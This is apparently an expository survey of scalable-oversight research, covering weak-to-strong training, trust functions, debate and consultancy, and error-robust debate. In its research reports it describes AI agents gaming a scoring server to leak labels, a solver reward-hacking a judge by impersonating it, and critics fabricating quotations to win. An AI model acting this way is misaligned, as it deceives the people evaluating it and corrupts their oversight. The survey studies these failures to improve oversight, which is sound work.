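The most accurate supervisor can produce the worst student. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) study one student trained by several supervisors. They prove that weighting each supervisor according to its own error, as methods for combining judges do, can make the student's avoidable error arbitrarily many times larger than it would be under the best weighting.

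In a simulation, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when the supervisor's errors were unstructured and 0.34 when they were structured. All of Li and Cai's experiments are synthetic, and their theory covers squared error and students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels. It is still an open question how often choosing a supervisor by accuracy would lead to the wrong choice for a real language model.

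### Two worlds with identical unlabelled data

Li and Cai also show that a user without trusted labels may be unable to tell whether training the student helps at all. In their example, every question comes with three fair coin tosses, $u$, $z$ and $v$, each recorded as +1 or −1. Supervisor 1 gives the label $2u + z + v$ and Supervisor 2 gives $-2u + z - v$. The student can represent $u$ and $z$ but not $v$, so it learns $2u + z$ from Supervisor 1 and $-2u + z$ from Supervisor 2.

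The true value is $\tfrac12 u + v$ in World A and $-\tfrac12 u - v$ in World B. The questions, the supervisors' labels and the trained students are the same in both.

Because the tosses are independent, the mean square of $au + bz + cv$ is $a^2 + b^2 + c^2$. In World A, the errors of Supervisor 1 and its student are

$$\text{supervisor: } \tfrac32 u + z \;\to\; 2.25 + 1 = 3.25,$$

$$\text{student: } \tfrac32 u + z - v \;\to\; 2.25 + 1 + 1 = 4.25.$$

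In World B they are

$$\text{supervisor: } \tfrac52 u + z + 2v \;\to\; 6.25 + 1 + 4 = 11.25,$$

$$\text{student: } \tfrac52 u + z + v \;\to\; 6.25 + 1 + 1 = 8.25.$$

The gain from training the student is −1 in World A, because Supervisor 1 is right about $v$ and the student loses that knowledge. The gain is 3 in World B, because Supervisor 1 has the sign of $v$ wrong and the student does better by leaving $v$ out. The misfit is 1 in both worlds, since the student differs from its supervisor only by $v$. Under Charikar and colleagues' theorem, the gain would be at least 1, but the theorem doesn't apply here because the student can't represent the whole truth.

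The two worlds are reversed for Supervisor 2. If the student is trained on a mixture of both supervisors' labels, the best weight for Supervisor 1 is 5/8 in World A and 3/8 in World B. Each of these weights gives a student error of 2 in the world it is meant for and 3 in the other. Equal weights give an error of 2.25 in both worlds, and no method without trusted labels can guarantee a lower error.

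The truth in World B is the negative of the truth in World A, so this is another case where the user has to find a sign. One exact trusted label is enough here. On a question where all three tosses are +1, the true value is 1.5 in World A and −1.5 in World B. Noisy labels and more supervisors raise the cost. With $m$ supervisors and $n$ trusted labels, Li and Cai give a method for choosing the weights whose expected excess error is at most

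$$\frac{V(m-1)}{n},$$

where $V$ is an upper limit on the mean squared label for any question. Five supervisors and 400 labels give an excess error of at most 1% of $V$. The size of the student's representation doesn't appear in the formula, so a larger student need not require more labels for this choice.

### When the errors follow a spurious correlation

A supervisor's errors often come from a pattern in its own training data. If most of the cows it saw stood on grass and most of the camels on sand, it may judge an animal by its background. The background is spuriously correlated with the answer, so the supervisor labels minority groups, such as cows on a beach, badly.

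Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, worked out when a student still improves on such a supervisor. This depends on the minority group's share of the labelled data that trained the supervisor, $\eta_\ell$, and its share of the unlabelled data that the supervisor labels for the student, $\eta_u$. If the shares are equal and there is enough unlabelled data, the student improves. If they differ, the gain tends to shrink in proportion to $(\eta_u - \eta_\ell)^2$ and can turn into a loss, even with unlimited unlabelled data.

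The formulas are simplest when the two models represent the background in unrelated ways and the test set is half minority. Apart from a common factor, the errors are then

$$\text{supervisor: } d + M\left(\tfrac12 - \eta_\ell\right)^2, \qquad \text{student: } 1 + M(\eta_u - \eta_\ell)^2.$$

Here $d$ is at least 2 and grows with the complexity of the supervisor's representation of the background, and $M$ measures how different the two groups look to the supervisor. If $d = 3$, $M = 40$ and $\eta_\ell = 0.4$, the supervisor's error is 3.4. If the unlabelled data has the same minority share, the student's error is 1. If that share is only 0.1, the student's error is 4.6, which is higher than the supervisor's.

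Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with pretrained image models on four benchmarks. Balancing the student's unlabelled data increased its gain when the supervisor had been trained on balanced data, and reduced it when the supervisor had been trained on the original, lopsided data. In the second case, balancing gave the student more examples of the neglected group, which the supervisor labelled badly, even though collecting more of them usually helps.

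Their remedy is to train the student a second time, using only the examples on which it is most confident. They also replace the usual cross-entropy with

$$\frac{1 - p^q}{q},$$

where $p$ is the probability the student gives to the supervisor's label and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. Cross-entropy grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, but this loss never exceeds $1/q$, so labels that the student strongly rejects have less influence. Nobody has to mark which examples belong to the minority.

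The experiments tested the remedy with a lopsided supervisor and balanced unlabelled data, and with a balanced supervisor and lopsided unlabelled data. Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 comparisons, by 4% to 12% in relative terms depending on the benchmark. On Waterbirds, where the background predicts the type of bird, accuracy on the worst group rose by 21% in relative terms. With a lopsided supervisor, part of the benefit comes from discarding minority examples. This brings the student's data closer to the supervisor's and gives the student fewer bad labels for the minority, but it doesn't add any good ones.

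### Trust functions

A user who can predict which of the supervisor's labels are wrong can leave them out. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, train a small neural network to make this prediction, using questions with known answers. The network's input is the supervisor's internal activations (the numbers the supervisor computes while answering) from the last layer at the last token of the answer. The network then scores the supervisor's labels on new questions, and the student trains only on the labels with the highest scores.

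The table shows the accuracy of five students. The "random" and "trusted" columns use equal numbers of weak labels, and the last column uses the same number of correct labels. In mathematics, the labels served as an answer key for reinforcement learning.

| Task | Supervisor | Student | Student before training | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
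| Multiple choice | Qwen3-0.6B (52.6%) | Qwen3-14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Multiple choice | OLMo2-1B (43.1%) | OLMo2-13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B (4.3%) | Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3-0.6B (6.9%) | Qwen3-14B | 0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
| Chess puzzles | OLMo2-1B (28.5%) | OLMo2-13B | 0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

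Trusted labels nearly always beat random ones. In five of the eight multiple-choice pairings, Uzunoğlu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between training on trusted labels and training on correct ones, and in one, trusted labels did better.

These figures are not comparable with the PGR of earlier studies because Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure recovery from the untrained student's accuracy, whereas PGR measures it from the supervisor's. The untrained OLMo2-13B was already so much more accurate than its supervisor that its PGR would be 0.81. Training on random weak labels would raise that to 0.83, and training on trusted ones to 0.99. By Uzunoğlu and colleagues' stricter measure, random labels recovered 12% of the possible improvement and trusted labels 96%.

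In chess, the Qwen students often did better with trusted labels than with correct ones. The trust function favours easier puzzles, which helps smaller students, but larger students didn't benefit from an equally easy set of random labels. About 5% of the trusted moves differed from the dataset's answer, but a chess engine often rated them higher, and replacing them with the dataset's moves made the students slightly worse. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also repeated the process, using each student as the next supervisor. Qwen3-14B reached 48.2% at the end of such a chain, compared with 44.1% when it learned directly from the smallest model.

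#### What the method assumes

The trust function needs training on labelled questions that resemble the new ones. In chess, its AUC was 0.84 with 1,000 labelled puzzles and 0.96 with 50,000. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct label gets a higher trust score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

The chess tests kept the same dataset throughout. In the multiple-choice tests, the trust function was trained on MMLU and then scored labels on other benchmarks. With OLMo2-1B as supervisor, the AUC was 1.00 on OpenBookQA but only 0.69 on SocialIQA, a test of everyday social reasoning. Performance also fell when the format changed, for instance from multiple choice to chess. A user with no labels for the new questions can't tell how well the trust function works on them.

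The shift that matters for oversight is from questions people can check to questions they can't. The closest test is in mathematics, where the trust function was trained on an easier dataset and then used to choose labels from a harder one. With the 1.7B supervisor, only 69% of the labels the trust function kept were correct. The students still performed almost as well as they did with correct labels, but random weak labels were enough for most of that performance. Selecting labels by trust score instead added 2.4 points for a 4B student and 0.6 for an 8B one.

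A preference for easy examples could also be a weakness. Burns and colleagues trained models only on correct answers to easy chess puzzles. The models improved on puzzles overall, but not on hard ones.

A small set of trusted labels from the new questions makes the method safer. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used such a set to choose a threshold for which labels to keep, aiming for fewer than 10% wrong. The threshold kept 16% of the labels, and the error rate was below the target.

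When there are several supervisors, their agreement can replace the trust function. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) sorts steps of biological reasoning by whether the supervisors agree on each step and on similar steps. This requires no expert labels for the steps, though the supervisors see the correct final answer. Errors that all the supervisors share would look reliable.

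### Automated research on the problem

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. On the task of predicting which chat answers people prefer, two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

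One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.93, finds a direction inside the student that separates better answers from worse ones. It finds this direction without labels, by requiring the student's preference to reverse when the two answers swap places. This leaves the sign unknown, so the method picks the sign that agrees with most of the supervisor's labels, then gives more weight to labels that match the result. The method therefore relies mostly on the student's own knowledge. If the supervisor had a negative J, the method would choose the wrong sign and teach the student to prefer worse answers.

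Another method estimates the supervisor's true and false positive rates separately for different kinds of examples. It combines each label with the student's initial prediction, giving the label less weight where the supervisor seems unreliable. This method had a PGR of 0.78.

The results transferred unevenly to other settings. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. Wen and colleagues then tried the method with the estimated error rates on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system. The improvement was half a point, which could be due to chance. They suspect they did not extract the model's initial preferences well enough for the method to use.

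The 0.97 is probably somewhat too high. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some exploited this by changing a single prediction to see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. Others tried many random seeds and kept the highest-scoring one. Capping submissions stopped these tricks only when the cap was very low, so results on new datasets are better evidence than the 0.97.

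### Does the student learn the truth or the judge?

The main objection to this approach is that training rewards the student for predicting the supervisor's verdict, errors included. A capable student could learn to predict what the supervisor would say instead of what is true. Paul Christiano and colleagues have described this danger for human supervisors, where a model simulates a person's judgment instead of reporting what it knows. With unlimited data and a flexible enough student, perfect imitation would be the best solution to the training problem, and the performance gap recovered (PGR) would be zero.

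Burns and colleagues found clear signs that students imitated their supervisors. When the supervisor was much smaller than the student, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. On the language benchmarks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 0.15, but finding that moment requires trusted labels. In many cases, students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. On yes-or-no questions, a perfect student would agree with the supervisor as often as the supervisor is right, so any higher agreement means that the student shares some of the supervisor's errors.

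But in other results, larger students repeated fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn them. The confidence term reduced imitation further, mainly on examples the supervisor had labelled wrongly. In a few cases, the student's answers matched the truth more closely than they matched its training labels.

It is doubtful that this would continue with human supervisors. A large language model is unlikely to have learned how a particular small model goes wrong, but it has been trained on an enormous amount of human text, including people's mistakes. It may therefore represent human errors well, and filtering would leave such errors in place. Burns and colleagues raise this concern themselves.

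They also point out that their students' pretraining data included examples of people doing similar tasks well, which may make the right answers unusually easy to draw out. The experiment with photographs is partial evidence against this worry. The students' vision models had learned from images without labels, yet the students still reached PGRs of 0.42 and 0.58.

A user with trusted labels can test for imitation by counting how many of the supervisor's errors the student repeats. Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 60 of 200 yes-or-no questions. A student that repeats 50 of those errors has mostly learned to predict the supervisor, while one that repeats 10 has mostly learned the task. But this test covers only questions with known answers, and the student may behave differently on questions nobody can check.

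## Giving a weak judge opposing arguments

Debate tries to improve a weak judge's verdicts by having stronger models argue in front of the judge. One model defends an answer, another may attack it, and the judge decides. Training a student on the judge's labels, by contrast, gives the judge no new information.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer unopposed. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes consultancy as a stand-in for ordinary training on human feedback, where the evaluator also hears only one side. In the standard version, the consultant is randomly assigned to defend either the right answer or a wrong one, so a judge who always believed the consultant would be right half the time. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend.

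### Why an objection can be easier to judge than an answer

Suppose a model claims that 2,021 is a prime number. To check this directly, a judge has to divide 2,021 by each of the 14 primes up to 43. But if an opponent points out that 43 × 47 = 2,021, the judge can confirm that the claim is false with a single multiplication. If the number were 2,017, which is prime, any factors the opponent made up would fail the same check.

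Debate relies on wrong answers having a flaw that the judge can recognise once someone else has found it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) argues that debate should give models a reason to find and explain such flaws, as long as the models get better at refuting arguments as well as making them.

A critic can also make the judge worse. Suppose the critic always attacks the answer. Of the answers the judge would otherwise have accepted, the critic gets it to reject a share $a$ of the incorrect ones and a share $b$ of the correct ones. The judge's new J is

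$$J_{\text{critic}} = J + a\,\text{FPR} - b\,\text{TPR}.$$

A judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 60% of incorrect ones has a J of 0.3. A critic with $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.1$ raises J to 0.57. A critic that is equally persuasive against correct and incorrect answers, with $a = b = 0.6$, lowers it to 0.12. For this judge, a critic raises J only if it is more than 1.5 times as persuasive against incorrect answers as against correct ones.

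In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges when the debaters could see evidence that the judge could not. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), Kenton and colleagues found weak effects or none when the judge could see everything.

### Adding a critic to training

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, an August 2026 paper from Google DeepMind, describes the effect of adding a critic to reinforcement learning. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve 66.7% of the validation problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that level but soon overtook the judge.

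The trained model played two roles. As the solver, it wrote a solution, and as the critic, it read the solution and wrote a short critique. It could reason privately in both roles. The judge read the exchange and decided eight separate times whether the solver's final answer was right. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy, except in one comparison run that based the rewards on them. They also trained the model without a critic for comparison.

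| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Accuracy after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% | Fell |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% | Held |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | Levelled off |

Adding the critic closed 2.1 points (45%) of the 4.7-point gap between training on the judge alone and training on correct answers. The gain is modest, and the stability after the peak may matter more in practice, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

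The researchers tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, the correlation between its verdicts and the truth. On any one question, random errors in those verdicts shrink a GRPO update by the same factor. The coefficient fell steadily without a critic, as the solver learned to win approval for wrong answers, but stayed stable for much longer when a critic was included.

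Without a critic, the solver learned crude tricks, such as inserting comments in which it impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 during training and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver did not learn these tricks, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

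In a separate experiment, the researchers used only a fifth of the training problems. The solver's skill at persuading the judge carried over to new problems better than its skill at mathematics. The researchers suggest that the judge's weaknesses, like a trigger phrase, stay the same from one question to the next.

The comparison rests on only three runs without a critic, four with one, and one with correct answers. The researchers put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They also cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only half of each batch trained the solver. These changes could delay exploitation by themselves, so a run without a critic at the same low rate would be a useful control.

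#### Weakening the judge further

The researchers then turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its responses to fewer than 50 words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. They compared three versions of the protocol, in which the judge saw the solution alone, the solution with a critique, or the solution with a critique and a rebuttal from the solver. The judge stayed most reliable when it saw both the critique and the rebuttal, and least reliable when it saw only the solution. The solver's accuracy followed the same order.

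Adding a rebuttal made the solver trained with the weakened judge nearly as accurate as the one trained with the standard judge and a critique alone. The rebuttal didn't help with the standard judge, which suggests that extra rounds help mainly when the judge can't work out the answer itself.

In another test, the researchers instructed the solver to give wrong answers. Its accuracy started much lower but peaked at a similar level, probably because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. The researchers call this a mild stress test. They did not try a model that had already learned to mislead through training.

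### Critics that exploit the judge

Early runs did not limit the length of critiques. The judge favoured long arguments, so the critic learned to write longer and longer attacks and won almost every debate. All solutions then earned nearly the same reward, so training could not favour the correct ones, and the solver's accuracy collapsed.

The critic has an advantage because it moves second. It can adapt its attack to the solution, while the solver has to write something that will survive any attack.

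To restore the balance, the researchers limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized longer ones. The critic's private reasoning could still be any length. Training went similarly under all three limits. At 150 words, the critic used bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the debate, but the solver's accuracy remained stable.

Even with these limits, the critic was not honest. Early in training it often confirmed correct solutions, as instructed, but late in training it rarely did, because it received more reward when the solver lost. Some of its objections were sound, such as pointing out a skipped step. Others were quibbles, such as whether a problem referred to real or complex numbers. With the weakened judge, it invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question.

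The researchers can tolerate some lying by the critic as long as the solver becomes more accurate, because after training they keep only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. But the word limits also restrict honest criticism. If a subtle error takes 300 words to explain, a critic limited to 150 may fail to convince the judge, and the wrong solution then earns a reward. The researchers think debate training probably leads the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in some way.

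A further experiment suggests that the judge is the main obstacle to better critiques. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when the researchers rewarded it for correct classifications, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict.

#### Worsening exploitation in a concurrent study

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Wells and colleagues trained a solver and a critic to debate mathematics, with a weaker language model as judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections.

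Task difficulty may explain part of the difference. Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, which could already solve most of their problems, and capped its reasoning at 768 tokens. The DeepMind researchers think the cap was meant to leave room for improvement. If most solutions are right, a critic rewarded only for rejections will find few real flaws and has more reason to invent some.

The solver can still improve while the judge gets worse, because training depends on differences between rewards. Suppose the critic persuades the judge to reject 80% of correct solutions and 95% of incorrect ones. The judge still accepts 20% of correct solutions and only 5% of incorrect ones, so J is 0.15 and training still favours correct solutions on average. Using the same judge to evaluate the finished model would be much more misleading, because it would reject most of the model's correct solutions.

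#### Does the critic need training?

In DeepMind's preliminary experiments, critics that did not learn alongside the solver were no better than having no critic. The research group Arcadia Alignment reached a different conclusion in 2026, using a substitute for training that needs less compute. For each problem, debaters that were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. The group then gave more weight to the solutions and critiques that did best with a weak judge.

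On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone lowered their accuracy. Adding an ordinary critique fixed this, and selecting the most effective critiques made no significant difference. But the main analysis covered only 28 problems. Selection can only find tricks the model already uses occasionally, whereas reinforcement learning can gradually develop new ones and spread them across problems. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that an untrained critic would be enough in a long training run.

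### When a critic gives the judge something useful

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues looked for a way to predict whether debate would help. They tested five pairs of models without training them. The stronger model in each pair proposed a solution to a programming problem or to an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, in which the solver must infer a rule from examples of coloured grids. It also acted as the critic, and could agree or disagree with the solution. The weaker model was the judge. They used open consultancy as the baseline.

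Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal mainly used macro-F1, which averages a judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions. In a discussion of their follow-up post, a reader objected that macro-F1 can favour a judge just for giving a more even mix of verdicts. They therefore rechecked the results with Youden's J in *When does debate help a weak judge?* The table gives the changes from consultancy to debate. The changes in J are twice the changes they report in balanced accuracy, which is the average of the judge's accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on incorrect ones.

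| Stronger model and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 | Change in J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | +0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | +0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | +0.26 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | −0.01 |

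Debate clearly helped the first three pairs and had no measurable effect on the other two. In the first three, the share of incorrect solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the first pair's gain in macro-F1 fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points, so the size of the benefit depends partly on the prompt's wording.

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better at classifying solutions than the judge is when shown only the solution, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. To test the second condition, they reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict and counted how often it had done some of its own checking. The three successful judges did so in at least 91% of full debates. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of consultancies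 but only 31% of debates, and the smallest Qwen judge in 67% of consultancies and 53% of debates.

All of the stronger models were better at checking solutions than at producing them, including those in the two unsuccessful pairs, so this difference alone doesn't explain why the other pairs succeeded. A critic's skill at checking is useful only if the judge lacks that skill.

Elasky and colleagues present their rule as a hypothesis, and five pairs are too few to establish it. Both conditions held in the three successes and neither held in the other two cases, so the experiment can't show whether either condition would be enough alone. Each pair also came from a single model family, whose members may share blind spots.

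The follow-up added mathematics problems, for a total of eight combinations of model pair and task. Debate beat consultancy in five of them. One was the gpt-oss pair on mathematics, where the judge's macro-F1 was 0.682 with consultancy and 0.746 with debate. But the same judge scored 0.750 when it read the solution without further argument, so consultancy lowered its score and debate left it about the same.

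Even the successful judges seem to mostly follow the critic. The judge of the larger Qwen pair identified 87.5% of the relevant cases (its recall) when the critic was right, but 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop is expected because critics are more likely to be wrong about hard problems.

Following the critic was fairly safe here because the critic could agree with a correct solution. Julian Michael, who has run several debate experiments, objected that this arrangement is more like a grader with extra help than an adversarial debate. DeepMind's critic earned rewards only by getting solutions rejected, and a judge that followed it would reject almost everything.

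The two studies also differ on rebuttals. Elasky and colleagues found that nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message and that further exchanges changed few verdicts. Their critics were not trained to persuade the judge, so rebuttals had less to correct than they did with DeepMind's weakened judge.

### Judges who already have an opinion

People often have a view before they hear any arguments. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged whether claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical masks. In each debate, one copy of GPT-4o argued that the claim was true and another that it was false, over three rounds in which the judge could ask questions. In consultancy,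 one copy argued for a randomly chosen side.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. Consultancy hurt the mainstream group, whose members were easier to talk out of a correct belief. When they started with the correct answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, only 39.5% of their final answers were correct, compared with 60.9% for the sceptical group. Among sceptical judges, debate's 4.7-point advantage over consultancy could be due to chance.

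In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) obtained less encouraging results. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, which in their experiments was that the AI system is usually right. They told participants that the system was correct most of the time but not always, and chose questions on which it was right 75% of the time. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language.

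In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions with two options, then discussed them with a language model and could change their answers. Half first read the model's arguments for both options. This group ended up 73% accurate, compared with 69% for the others, but the analysis found no significant overall benefit from the arguments. Across both groups, people were right 71% of the time, less often than if they had always accepted the model's answer. The opposing arguments made people less inclined to follow the model, and an exploratory analysis found that the arguments improved accuracy on questions the model had got wrong.

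In the second study, 106 people each worked through 48 questions. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and explanation, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4. People scored 73% with the list and 74% without it. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. Ten other people who searched the web without seeing an AI answer also scored 73%.

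#### Why the two results can both be right

Rahman and colleagues found that opposing arguments helped, while Recchia and colleagues found no overall gain. The procedures differed in several ways. Recchia's judges read two short arguments, a much weaker aid than the three-round debate that Rahman's judges watched. The adviser's reliability also matters a great deal, and Rahman's consultant was right about half the time, compared with three-quarters of the time for Recchia's model.

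Rahman and colleagues report enough detail to estimate how much this matters. Their judges sided with the consultant in 84% of the sessions where it was right and in 63% of those where it was wrong, so their J was 0.21. In the debates, they chose the right side 70% of the time and the wrong side 30% of the time, for a J of 0.40. If the consultant had been right 75% of the time and the judges had behaved in the same way, their accuracy would have been

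$$0.75 \times 84\% + 0.25 \times 37\% \approx 72\%,$$

which is slightly higher than the 70% they achieved with debate. Consultancy would overtake debate once the consultant was right about 70% of the time, even though debate is better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Accepting every answer from a model that is right 75% of the time would also be better than relying on a judge with the debate group's error rates, because even the answers that judge rejected would be right 56% of the time. The judge could still be useful in training, where accepting everything would teach the model nothing. This calculation assumes that people react to a reliable adviser as they do to an unreliable one, but they might trust the reliable one more and miss more of its mistakes.

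The results of Recchia and colleagues are therefore not strong evidence against debate. In the version published at AAAI, *Confirmation Bias* (2026), they write that their null results apply only to the simple protocols they tested and provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general.

#### Newer experiments with people

Carro, Mester and colleagues reported five experiments with 507 people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technical topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each person judged only one debate, so no earlier debate could affect their judgment. Roughly half started with a false belief about the general topic.

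Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, accuracy was 51.3% before and 48.8% after. The debate group started ten points lower, which left it more room to improve, but it finished nearly nine points higher. Weighted voting by several judges reached 65.3% accuracy.

Language models did not benefit as consistently. GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Rahman and colleagues had found larger benefits for AI judges. Debate made Qwen2.5-7B 19 points more accurate than consultancy did, and copies of GPT-4o that imitated the human participants reached 78.5% accuracy. These differences fit the proposal that the benefit depends on what each judge does with the arguments, but neither study measured how often its judges checked them.

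None of these debaters had practised persuading a human judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested what might happen if they had. They generated debates about detective stories in which one model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's speeches to make them longer or to add jargon, logical fallacies or anchoring, which exploits people's tendency to rely too heavily on what they hear first. The rewrites did not change the facts of the story.

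Among 369 people, the rewriting shifted verdicts towards the manipulated side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). Liu and colleagues applied it equally often to the side accusing the culprit and the side accusing the innocent suspect. The effects of individual tactics were too uncertain to distinguish from chance. The study kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six language models, so ordinary rhetoric might have less effect.

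A shift of this size would matter for an only moderately reliable judge. If the same shift occurred in Rahman and colleagues' debates and only the wrong side used such tactics, accuracy would fall from 70.1% to 61.5%, and J from 0.40 to 0.23. The effects might partly cancel if both sides used them, but Liu and colleagues did not test this, since they manipulated only one side of each debate.

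## Oversight when the judge's errors are in unknown places

A debate judge who can't check a whole answer still has to settle the smaller questions that the debate reduces it to. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) explicitly requires that people reward correct answers reliably enough across the questions that reach them. Developers could correct or invert people's wrong verdicts if they knew where the errors were, but often they don't know.

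*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) replaces this condition with a weaker one. People may be wrong on a small share ε of questions, and nobody needs to know which ones. Geoffrey Irving was then chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

### Letting the attacker rewrite answers

In the theory of debate, the right answer to a hard question is the result of a huge computation that sometimes uses a person's judgment. Running all of it would take too much computing, so two debaters argue about the result and the judge looks at only a small part of the computation. Irving later pointed out that if human errors would make the full computation's result wrong, even a perfect shortcut to that result doesn't help.

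Irving's proposal adds one rule to a debate in which a defender argues for a claim and an attacker tries to refute it. The attacker chooses a set of questions on which to reject the judge's answers. Whenever the debate reaches one of them, the attacker may replace the judge's answer with any other. The set must be small:

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mu}\left(R(x) = 1\right) \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $R(x) = 1$ means that the attacker rejects the judge's answer to question $x$, and $\mu$ is the distribution of questions used to measure the share.

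If there are 1,000 equally likely yes-or-no questions and ε is 1%, the attacker can rewrite up to ten answers. If the defender's argument needs five particular answers to be "yes", the attacker can defeat it by rewriting one of them. If the argument instead needs a majority of 25 separate answers to be "yes", and the judge says "yes" to all 25, ten rewrites leave 15 and the argument still holds. If the judge had said "yes" to only 22, ten rewrites would leave 12, and the argument would fail.

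The rule protects against false claims because the attacker can use the rewrites to correct the judge. If the judge is wrong on at most ten questions, an attacker who knows the true answers can correct all ten, and the defender of a false claim then has to win on true answers. Irving's result is that when the debaters have unlimited computing power, the defender can win if and only if some argument for the claim is robust to errors on a share ε of questions.

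This protection makes true claims harder to establish, since the attacker may also rewrite correct answers. A majority argument whose answers should all be "yes" needs at least 21 answers to survive ten rewrites. If all ten of the judge's own errors also fall within the argument, it needs at least 41. In a discussion of UK AISI's research agenda, Irving suggests that a debate should report uncertainty when the attacker can flip the result in this way.

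### Which questions count

The 1% limit could apply to the questions people normally face, or to the questions that reach the judge once the debaters have learned to play well. Irving warns that the two sets can be very different. Suppose people are wrong on ten of 1,000 ordinary questions, and a debate puts 25 questions to the judge, including those ten. The judge's error rate is then 1% on ordinary questions but 40% in the debate, so a low error rate on ordinary questions does not guarantee safety.

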